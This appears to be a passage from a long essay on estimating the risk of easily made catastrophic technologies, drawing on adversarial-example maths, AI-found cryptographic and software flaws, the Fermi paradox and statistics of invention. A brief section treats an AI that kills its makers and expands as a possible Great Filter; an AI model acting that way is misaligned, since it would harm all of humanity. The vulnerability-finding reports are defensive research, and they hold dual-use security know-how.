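In one example, √d was about 400, and random noise strong enough to make the classifier label a cauliflower as an artichoke was plainly visible. The formula assumes the classifier's decision boundary is nearly flat near the picture.

A factor of 400 in size makes a far greater difference in probability. With a flat boundary and √d = 400, a random change ten times as long as r has less than a 10⁻³⁰⁰ chance of crossing it. Someone could test such a program with random noise of that strength for the age of the universe without finding out that a particular change a tenth as large would defeat it.

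Fawzi and colleagues also considered searchers with partial control, who can choose the best change only within a random set of m dimensions. The change then needs to be √(d/m) times r. With control over 1 percent of the dimensions, the factor is 10 instead of 400. They tested this on four combinations of program and picture collection, using 1,000 pictures for each, and the average result was within 10 percent of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise, such as noise that affects only a few pixels.

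These results suggest that a natural record may show little about what a deliberate search could find, because it is mostly a test against random noise. They don't show that civilization has a nearby boundary of this kind. The researchers also had an unusually easy target, because they knew exactly how each program worked and could try as many changes as they liked without consequences.

### Forty thousand molecules

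In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, published an experiment in which they made their drug-design software look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they tried this after they were invited to speak about misuse at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, a computer made in 2015 produced 40,000 candidate molecules.

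The output included known chemical weapons, so the software's score evidently reflected real toxicity. It also included many new molecules that the software rated as more toxic than a notorious existing weapon. Reversing the search took little effort because the company had already built a toxicity score to make drugs safer. Nielsen argues more generally that people who understand and control a system well enough to improve it can usually also make it worse.

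But the researchers deliberately made and tested none of the proposed molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. A molecule may be impossible to make, or may fall apart before it reaches anyone. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told the magazine that past programmes had repeatedly found that what "seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Even a correctly predicted poison would lack the amplifier that an easy catastrophic technology needs, because a poison doesn't copy itself. The experiment shows that software can produce a list of candidates, an early step of a search, with very little effort.

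### Weaknesses that experts had missed

Searchers get a much better signal from trying to break codes than from predicting toxicity, because anyone who claims to have broken a code can usually prove it by forging a signature or recovering a secret key. In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses that experts had looked for and missed.

HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital messages, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions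 remained impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real messages.

Previous research had greatly narrowed the search. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

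RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had made it cheaper to forge signatures and factor keys for an old 1024-bit version. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the reduction in computing costs at a factor of 3.5, which is far smaller than the improvement against HAWK. A search can only find shortcuts that exist, and decades of study may have left fewer to find in RSA than in a new proposal.

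That explanation does not hold for all established codes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had, while testing unreleased models, found flaws in some of the codes that keep the internet secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods. So a flaw can go unnoticed for as long as a system has existed, and two groups can then find it within months of each other once their tools improve.

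### When a failed search is evidence

A failed search is more informative when the searcher is competent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a code has a serious weakness, and a team tries to find it. If the team would have a 90 percent chance of finding a weakness that exists, its failure reduces the probability to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent

If the team would have only a 10 percent chance of finding such a technology if one existed, its failure reduces the probability that one exists from 20 percent to about 18 percent. A blind search with almost no chance of success leaves that probability at about 20 percent, however many guesses it makes.

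CIRG, a group of cryptographers, applies similar reasoning in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Lattice cryptography is a leading way to protect messages against quantum computers. The paper assesses a separate set of results from Anthropic, including a new attack far too slow to threaten current standards and an unsuccessful search for better attacks on several other systems. CIRG treats the unsuccessful search as part of the "meaningful evidence" that some of those systems are secure. It asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each, because outsiders can't judge a failed search without this information.

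Two years of expert review looked like strong evidence that HAWK was safe, but the reviewers were evidently less likely to find this weakness than they seemed, which shows how easily people can overestimate a search's chance of success. The evidence is worse for easy catastrophic technologies, since nobody has published a systematic search for them and there are good reasons not to conduct one.

### The need for a reliable signal

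Directed search works only as well as its results can be checked. The attack on HAWK was relatively easy to check because researchers could run it from start to finish. The same model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. This attack is still far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning by hand. The model found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

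Searchers get even poorer feedback on civilization-scale harm. A group can't test whether a technology would devastate civilization without devastating it, and can't reset the world to try a slightly different design. Smaller tests may not show what would happen at full scale, because people change their behaviour, repair systems and organize defences.

A searcher may still be able to test some parts safely, as the researchers who built the AI-powered worm did on an isolated network. Good theory can sometimes make a full test unnecessary. Physicists were so confident in the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima that they never tested a complete one beforehand. Castle Bravo's designers also trusted their calculations, but their bomb was far more powerful than they expected. A group that wants to cause harm may not mind an error that makes the result larger than planned.

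The lack of a full test matters most for plans with many uncertain steps. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan has about an 11 percent chance of working. If testing the parts raises each step's chance to 99 percent, the plan's chance rises to about 90 percent. But a low chance of success per attempt gives limited protection if many groups try. If a hundred groups each make one independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

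### How much would accurate simulation help?

An accurate simulation would give a searcher the missing signal without causing a real disaster. The accuracy needed depends on how rare the target is.

Suppose that one design in a million works, and that every working design passes a simulation, but so does one in a thousand of the others. Among a billion designs, about 1,000 that work and a million that don't would pass, so only about one in a thousand of the passing designs would work. If only one in a million of the non-working designs passed, about half of the passing designs would work. A simulation that seems very accurate on ordinary designs can therefore still produce mostly false positives when the target is extremely rare. A code-breaker can discard the false positives by running each attack, but someone looking for a way to devastate civilization can't check candidates that way.

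Simulation would probably be most useful for software and simple physical processes, where the rules are known and a model can include most of what matters. It would be less reliable for living things in a changing environment, and least reliable for predicting how a whole society would react. Nielsen reports that experts disagree sharply about whether AI models will soon be able to design complex biological systems from scratch. But even a simulation that covered only the technical parts would remove much of the trial and error that has made new weapons slow and expensive to develop.

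Searching a simulation could also provide evidence that natural records cannot. If a capable searcher explored an accurate simulation and found nothing dangerous, that would count against the existence of dangerous designs of the kinds the search covered, including ones that chance would never have produced. But this would work only if the simulation contained the relevant physics. A perfect simulation of everything physicists knew in 1937 would not have included nuclear fission, so searching it could neither have found the atomic bomb nor ruled it out.

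## What a silent sky says about other civilizations

Other civilizations would provide the only natural record of deliberate searches for new technology, since the records from cosmic rays and bacteria cover only blind trials. Suppose astronomers could follow 300 civilizations through their first thousand years of science, and none destroyed itself. The rule of three would put the chance of self-destruction in that period below 1 percent per civilization. This limit would apply to us only roughly, since other planets have different living things and materials.

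Astronomers have found no other civilizations, so we have no record of what happened to any. But this absence may be evidence of easy catastrophic technologies, because we would also find no one if most civilizations destroyed themselves soon after learning science.

### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many planetary systems are much older than ours, so another civilization could have reached us long ago. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the lack of any sign of other civilizations. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the whole galaxy in a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light they might take twenty million, still far less than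 the billions of years life took to produce us. Even if most civilizations preferred to stay at home, a single one that expanded could settle the galaxy.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads between the stars. They include the right kind of star system, the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, tool-using animals and humanity's present stage. Since nobody seems to have completed the last step, at least one of the nine must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson calls the combined improbability the Great Filter. We may have a long future if the hard steps are behind us, but if the earlier steps were easy, nearly every civilization at our stage must fail to expand, and we should expect to fail too.

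Even a small part of the filter would be bad news if it lay ahead. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, starts from more than 10²⁰ visible stars that are billions of years old, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilization. The filter must therefore be a factor of at least 10²⁰. If a tenth of it, on a logarithmic scale, is still to come, that part is a factor of

(10²⁰)^0.1 = 10² = 100

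and our chance of expanding is at most 1 percent.

Bostrom thinks the likeliest late filter is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always destroys them. It would have to destroy far more than 99 percent of them, because if ten million civilizations arose, a 99 percent loss would still leave 100,000 to fill the galaxy. Asteroids and volcanoes are poor candidates because some civilizations would escape them by luck. Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless, because if life had begun there independently, life would probably be common, and more of the filter would have to come later.

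Hanson suspects that most of the filter is in biology. One objection is that life appeared early in Earth's history, which seems to suggest that it starts easily. Hanson replies by imagining someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last three take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on average. So the time a hard step took doesn't show how hard it was. Life could have started early here even if it almost never starts anywhere else.

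### How best guesses create a paradox

People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the average lifespan of a detectable civilization. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that these single guesses hide how little anyone knows about some of the factors.

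"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which nine factors are multiplied together to get the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each is set to its midpoint, 0.1, the chance is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations because a minority of draws produce far more than that, while in half of the draws the expected number is below about nine.

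The real uncertainty is much greater. Nobody knows how often chemistry produces life, and Sandberg and colleagues represent that rate with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 powers of ten. They find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even though the average in their model is 27 million civilizations per galaxy. Combining other researchers' published guesses at random, including many optimistic ones, still gives a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

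An empty sky is therefore not very surprising, even if no technology destroys civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how much the silence should change the estimate of each factor, and found that it mainly changes the most uncertain ones. If nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the median estimate for the share of suitable planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median estimate for a civilization's lifespan hardly changes. With the other evidence they considered, such as searches of nearby stars, the median lifespan falls by at most a factor of about two.

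This would no longer hold if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten. It might also fail if the share of civilizations that become detectable were extremely uncertain. The model assumes that this share is at least 1 percent, so it largely leaves out the kind of technology Bostrom has in mind, which would stop almost every civilization before it became detectable.

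### Does our own existence point to a filter ahead?

In *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, Katja Grace (2010) argues that most of the filter is probably still to come. She uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats a possible world as more likely the more observers it has in your situation. Grace imagines three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the middle stage. Only one planet reaches the last stage, and the filter is equally likely to be in any of three places.

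| Where the filter is | Planets that reach our stage | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Between the first stage and ours | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| After our stage | 3 | 33% | 60% |

With a million planets instead of three, a filter ahead would be almost certain.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) turns this into a general rule. Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand across the universe. Under SIA, one should divide the starting probability of each value of q by q. Someone who thought 1/2 and 1/1,000 equally likely would end up 99.8 percent confident in the lower value. The same adjustment applies to every independent danger that all civilizations face, so a widespread preference for staying at home can't account for the whole adjustment.

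In this model, another sky survey that found nobody would not change the estimate of q, because the pessimism comes from SIA and the fact that we arose in an unoccupied region. The same reasoning also predicts that the top practical speed of spacecraft is surprisingly low, since fast expansion would have left less room for civilizations like ours. Olson and Ord suggest this as a test. If very fast interstellar travel starts to look practical, both the speed prediction and the pessimism about q lose credibility.

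The main objection is that SIA favours a different conclusion even more strongly. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, points out that a civilization spread across many galaxies could simulate vast numbers of people at our stage on computers. If there were a trillion times as many simulated people as natural ones in Grace's scenario, SIA would favour the simulations by a trillion to one. We should then conclude that we are in a simulation run by a civilization that survived, rather than that a filter lies ahead. Anyone who rejects this as absurd has a similar reason to distrust Grace's conclusion.

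A more basic objection to SIA is that if one theory of physics implied a trillion times as many observers as another, SIA would make it a trillion times as likely before anyone did an experiment. Grace (2010) found in a later thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, that two rival principles can also raise the estimated risk of extinction, though one of them gives different results depending on who counts as a comparable observer. Grace calls all three principles contentious and says at most one is correct. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* holds that our existence is hardly any evidence about how common life is, and if that is right, the argument fails from the start. The argument is too disputed to support a large change in anyone's estimate.

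### Which disasters would leave the sky silent

A disaster could explain the silence only if civilizations never recovered from it. Bostrom notes that a civilization on a much older planet could have collapsed a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. A disaster that killed 15 percent of a population would therefore not explain the silence, because the survivors would have plenty of time to try again. The disaster would also have to strike before the civilization launched self-replicating probes, because, as *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out, the probes could continue without their makers.

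| Disaster | What it leaves behind | Could it explain the silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse with survivors | People who can rebuild | No |
| A disease that kills everyone | Nothing that can leave the planet | Yes, if it happened almost everywhere |
| Replicators that consume one biosphere | Machines or microbes that stay there | Yes, if it happened almost everywhere |
| An AI that kills its makers and expands | Activity around many stars | Not if the expansion is visible |
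| Vacuum decay | A bubble growing at the speed of light | No, because it would have destroyed us too |

A disease seems unlikely to destroy every civilization because it depends on the biology of its hosts, which probably differs from planet to planet. A danger that came straight from physics would be a better candidate, since every civilization has the same laws to discover.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI destroys civilizations before they can settle other planets. This would explain the silence only if the AI also died out or stayed at home. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an online essay on "unfriendly AI", argues that an AI that killed its makers and spread to other stars would be as noticeable as a civilization that spread that far. The more civilizations reach our stage, the harder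 it is to believe that such an AI usually replaces them.

One reader replied that nobody would see an AI coming if it expanded at almost the speed of light. But its arrival would have prevented us from evolving, and if such expansion were common, most civilizations with empty skies would have appeared much earlier than ours. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless estimates that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. In its model, newcomers like us can appear only where expanding civilizations have not yet arrived, so an empty neighbourhood is partly an observer selection effect. If expanding civilizations start out as quiet ones, we could expect even one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations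 started expanding.

Machines might also expand without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that they might send out only quiet probes, archives or "seed systems". If so, the silence would be weaker evidence that other civilizations have died out.

### How much should the silence change an estimate?

A short calculation gives a rough limit. Let k be the probability, before considering the sky, that some technology destroys virtually every civilization and leaves nothing visible. Let r be the probability that the sky would be silent without such a technology, for example because life is rare. If the technology guarantees silence, then

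P(such a technology exists, given silence) = k ÷ (k + (1 − k)r)

Suppose k is 1 percent. If r is 52 percent, the chance that Sandberg and colleagues give for our being alone in the galaxy, the silence raises k to 1.9 percent. If r is 38 percent, their figure for the observable universe, the silence raises k to 2.6 percent. The silence cannot multiply k by more than 1/r, so it can't be strong evidence for a universal killer while there is a good chance that life is rare. If civilizations hide or space travel is impractical, r would be larger and the change smaller. But if finding life that arose independently on Mars helped to reduce r to 5 percent, the silence would raise k to 17 percent.

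Even if life is rare, we could still be in danger, because, as Bostrom points out, there could be one filter behind us and another ahead. If no other civilization has reached our stage, none has tested the technologies we are about to develop, so we have to judge their danger from other evidence.

Most easy catastrophic technologies would not destroy every civilization. A technology that destroyed half of them, or caused a collapse from which people could recover, would barely help explain the silence. The sky could look the same whether there were no such technologies or hundreds, so its silence should hardly change an estimate of how many there are.

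## Statistics of past inventions

Human history is the only record of deliberate invention we can study. No invention in it has destroyed the civilization that made it, although Bostrom suggests that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight overseas could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. This long run of survivable inventions puts only a very weak limit on how common black balls are.

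### A million clean draws

Suppose people have drawn a million inventions from Bostrom's urn, and none was a black ball. If the draws were random and independent, the rule of three puts the share of black balls below three in a million. At that limit, the next million inventions would contain three black balls on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. This maximum chance stays the same if past and future draws increase together, so a billion draws without a black ball would still allow a 95 percent chance of one in the next billion.

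The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, gives an estimate instead of a bound. It starts by treating every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. After n clean draws, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this rule gives a probability of almost exactly one half that a second run as long as the first will also be clean, whether n is a thousand or a billion.

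*A toy model for technological existential risk* (Harling, 2020) uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that a new technology will cause human extinction in the next century. The estimate depends on what counts as a draw.

| One draw is | Past draws counted from | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| A year | The start of farming, about 10,000 years ago | 1% |
| A year | About 250 years ago | 28% |
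| A year of one person's life | 1750 | 62% |
| A billion dollars of economic output | 1750 | 90% |

The estimates vary because, when n is large, the formula depends only on the ratio of future draws to past ones, and that ratio changes with whether draws are measured by time or by economic output. The next century is 1 percent as long as the time since farming began, but Harling expects it to produce more than nine times as much as the world economy has since 1750. Harling warns against taking the model too literally, and concludes only that the lack of harm so far is a poor reason for confidence.

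John Venn and John Maynard Keynes were among the many who ridiculed Laplace's rule, according to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989). According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule usually overestimates the chance of something unprecedented because it gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening at the first opportunity. Nuño Sempere, replying to Harling, wanted to allow some chance that the urn holds no black balls. Laplace's rule gives that possibility no weight, so it implies that a black ball will certainly be drawn eventually.

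The starting assumption makes an enormous difference. Each row below uses the same million clean draws.

| Starting assumption about the share of black balls | Chance of at least one in the next million draws |
|---|---|
| Every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 50% |
| Every power of ten between one in a trillion and 1 is equally likely | 5% |
| There is a 50% chance of no black balls, and otherwise every share is equally likely | 1 in 2 million |

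The last figure is so small because an urn without black balls would always produce a million clean draws, while such a run would be very unlikely if every share of black balls were equally likely. *More lessons from the six box toy experiment* (2017) has a smaller example. Someone picks one of six boxes at random. Each holds five balls, with a different number of white ones, from none to five. After 100 draws with replacement and no white ball, the chance that the next is white is 4 × 10⁻¹¹, while Laplace's rule would give about 1 percent. The tiny figure is correct because the player knows that in any box with a white ball, at least one ball in five is white. Nobody knows anything comparable about inventions. The philosopher John Norton warns that precise probabilities can be mere artefacts of an unsuitable method, and the table above looks like a case of this.

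### Types seen only once

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a different approach while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It uses the number of types that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next draw is a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ number of draws

The share of past draws whose type appears only once in the record is a fair guide to how often the next draw will be of a new type. This is because a draw removed at random from the record would be new to the rest only if its type appeared nowhere else. For example, if a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, including 50 that are each the only one of their species, the next butterfly has about a 5 percent chance of belonging to a new species.

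People usually recognize three kinds of weapon of mass destruction: nuclear, chemical and biological. The Good–Turing estimate for a fourth kind can take almost any value.

| What counts as a draw | Number of draws | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next draw is a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first invention of each kind | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Each state's programme to make one kind | Dozens | 0 | 0% |
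| Every invention in history | 1 million | 3 | 3 in a million |

None of these counts is clearly right. The method requires independent draws, but most weapons programmes learned from earlier ones. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but Bostrom says the Soviets would have succeeded without them within another year or two, so one could reasonably count the bomb as one invention or two. The division into kinds is just as arbitrary, since counting hydrogen bombs separately from fission bombs would turn three kinds into four. Even a good estimate of how often new kinds appear would not show how many of them would be easy to make.

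Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for predicting novelty and mentions Bostrom's urn as a possible use. The oldest, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, puts the chance that the next draw is new at 1/(T + 1) after T draws. A later rule also counts K, the number of new things seen so far:

(αK + θ) ÷ (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how much novelty a person expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty leads them to expect more. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives De Morgan's rule. If a million draws have produced 1,000 types, De Morgan's rule gives about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the next draw is a new type, but raising α to 0.5 makes it about 1 in 2,000. Schipper treats both numbers as part of a person's beliefs, because humanity's short written history provides only limited data on creativity.

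### Counting software flaws

Software flaws are a better test of such methods, because people can check and count them. If two people search the same program independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

total flaws ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose A and B each find 100 flaws, and only five are on both lists. B found five of A's 100, so B has probably found about 5 percent of all flaws. That would make the total about 2,000, of which roughly 1,800 remain unknown. If 99 were on both lists, almost none would be left to find.

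This works only if the searchers are independent and every flaw is about equally easy to find. Searchers who use the same tool will find many of the same flaws, so the estimate of how many flaws remain will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they look in different places, because they will rarely find the same flaws.

Good data on software flaws are rare because people who plan to use a flaw keep it secret. The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on unusual access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and all the flaws were "zero-days", meaning that no public fix existed. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. Outsiders found and disclosed less than 1 percent of the flaws over 90 days, about 5.7 percent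 in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years.

Ablon and Bogart thought the small overlap might mean that flaws are "dense", so that there is usually another one to find, or that each is very hard to find. They also suggested that private and public researchers look for different flaws with different techniques, which would make the overlap a poor guide to the total number of flaws. Using the formula also requires knowing how many flaws outsiders had found in the same software.

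The numbers may not have been typical even then. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average life of a zero-day at closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the data set was small and possibly unusual. The data also show how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry more about rivals who find the same flaws and keep them secret.

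### Is the stock running out?

In 2026 AI models became much better at finding software flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in the Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) reported that about six weeks later Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 more flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The first search had been far from complete. The second found 12 times as many flaws, mainly because the model was better.

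The same thing happened across the industry. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) quotes a claim that 3 percent of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. These totals count discoveries, so they can rise steeply while the number of undiscovered flaws falls.

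The case for depletion comes mostly from Mozilla. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Mozilla believes it has "turned the corner" and that defenders can now win decisively, provided software stays simple enough for people to understand. Mozilla has found no category of flaw that people can find and Claude Mythos can't. David Shipley, quoted in Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security* (2026), says a skilled person could have found everything Mythos did. If both are right, the many flaws now being found include few or no new types.

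Mozilla also has evidence that a design change can remove many flaws at once. Researchers had repeatedly escaped one of Firefox's internal barriers by altering shared templates that the browser's code relies on. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes logs in which the AI tried this route many times and failed. These failures are evidence that the change worked, because the AI was clearly capable and was trying a route that had succeeded before.

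Curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, has some of the most heavily audited code in the world, but by October there was little sign that its undiscovered vulnerabilities were running out. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that reports were still arriving as fast as before and that few were nonsense. Some were duplicates because several people were running the same tools, so including them in the overlap formula would underestimate how many vulnerabilities remain.

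New flaws also replace old ones as programmers write more code. Hendrix and Faler describe outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organizations that suggest hurried repairs are breaking things too. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that no search could remove every flaw, because a specification never states perfectly what people want a program to do. Modern programs also depend on other organizations' code, which nobody can inspect as a whole.

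The evidence strongly suggests that the stock of software flaws was much larger than earlier searches had revealed, as one would expect given the weaknesses that experts missed in HAWK and RSA. It is much less clear whether the stock is now shrinking, because the tools and the number of people using them changed at the same time. The best sign of shrinkage would be the same tool finding fewer and fewer flaws in unchanged software for the same effort. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group wrote in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (July 2026) that "nobody knows how it'll all play out".

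The number of inventions made so far depends on both what there is to find and how well people have searched. A million inventions without a black ball might mean that black balls are rare, or that nobody has yet searched well enough to find one.

### Linked draws and a growing urn

All the urn calculations assume independent draws, but inventions come in families. Suppose the million inventions all came from 1,000 basic discoveries, and that the inventions from any one discovery are either all safe or include a black ball. The record then contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the rule of three limits the share of dangerous discoveries to three in a thousand. The draws aren't random either. Most inventors are looking for something that people will want to buy or use, so their record says little about what somebody looking for a weapon would find. (The bias from our own survival matters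 less, since most of these disasters would leave people to record them.)

A more basic problem is that the contents of the urn change. Bostrom remarks that the urn must be "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others. In the urn model from *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), drawing a colour for the first time adds several new colours to the urn, as when the first computers made software possible. Later draws therefore come partly from colours that were not in the urn when the record began.

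*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models inventions as combinations of earlier ones, and finds a long, slow start followed by a sudden steep rise. This happens because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. Doubling the number of technologies from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000, and about three-quarters of those pairs include at least one new technology. If danger comes from combinations, even testing every old pair would leave most of the current ones untested.

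Not every possible pair is worth trying, and each new invention may take more research than the last, so the real growth could be much slower. New inventions can also make older dangers less serious, as vaccines do. Harling points out that if black balls lie deeper in the urn, future draws would be riskier than past ones, and the clean record would be less informative because nobody should have expected a black ball near the top.

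### A map of the urn

If past inventions are such weak evidence about what remains in the urn, it might be better to look into the urn directly. Ćirković proposes doing this with a map of possible technologies. He argues that technology can always be mapped because engineers develop it in steps, and they can usually explain each step in terms of technologies that already exist or are close to existing. The map would also include technologies that known physics allows but nobody has built. He suggests one possible starting point, a method tried in the aerospace industry that can combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations while allowing for uncertainty in each.

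Ćirković considers the objection that such a map would be too complex. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak and indirect, and some dangers may work through social effects that are even harder to model. The number of combinations is also daunting, since a thousand technologies can form about 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four.

Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that sceptics have to show that the map can't be made. But these examples are at least as much evidence against the map as for it. Wright helped invent the aeroplane and still could not foresee what it would do, and the mapmakers would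 have to make similar judgements about thousands of technologies.

A good map could itself be dangerous, because it would list black balls and their locations. Bostrom calls a risk that comes from spreading true information an "information hazard", and such a map would be an extreme case. It would be hard to keep secret. If 200 people worked on it and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 percent.

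A coarse map that showed only risky areas of research would reveal less than a detailed one. Bostrom thinks people can already recognize some of these areas, such as research that would make bomb fuel easier to produce. They could slow that work and speed up protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that defences are ready first. The map would help only with dangers that people can recognize in advance. In early 1933, a map based on Rutherford's judgement would not have marked nuclear physics as risky.

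## Whether the remaining discoveries are expensive

A record of invention without catastrophe would be more reassuring if small groups could not make the remaining discoveries. A simple argument that they can't is that people tend to make easy discoveries first, so whatever is left after centuries of searching should need large teams and budgets. If so, only governments and large companies could develop a catastrophic technology that is still unknown, and there are few enough of these to watch.

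This argument works only if discoveries get more expensive over time and technologies that were expensive to discover are also expensive to use.

### Fishing out

The economist Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish. Each catch leaves fewer fish, so the next one may take longer. Economists call this "fishing out". Jones also allows for the opposite effect, in which past discoveries make researchers better at finding new ones. One equation covers both:

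new ideas per year = ν × (number of researchers) × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas found so far and ν is a constant. As the stock grows, each researcher finds fewer new ideas if φ is negative (fishing out) and more if φ is positive.

Fishing out does not necessarily make a dangerous discovery harder. Suppose one of the 100 fish is poisonous, and anglers have a 1 percent chance of catching each fish on any given day. Once they have caught half of the other fish, their daily catch has roughly halved, but they still have a 1 percent chance each day of catching the poisonous one.

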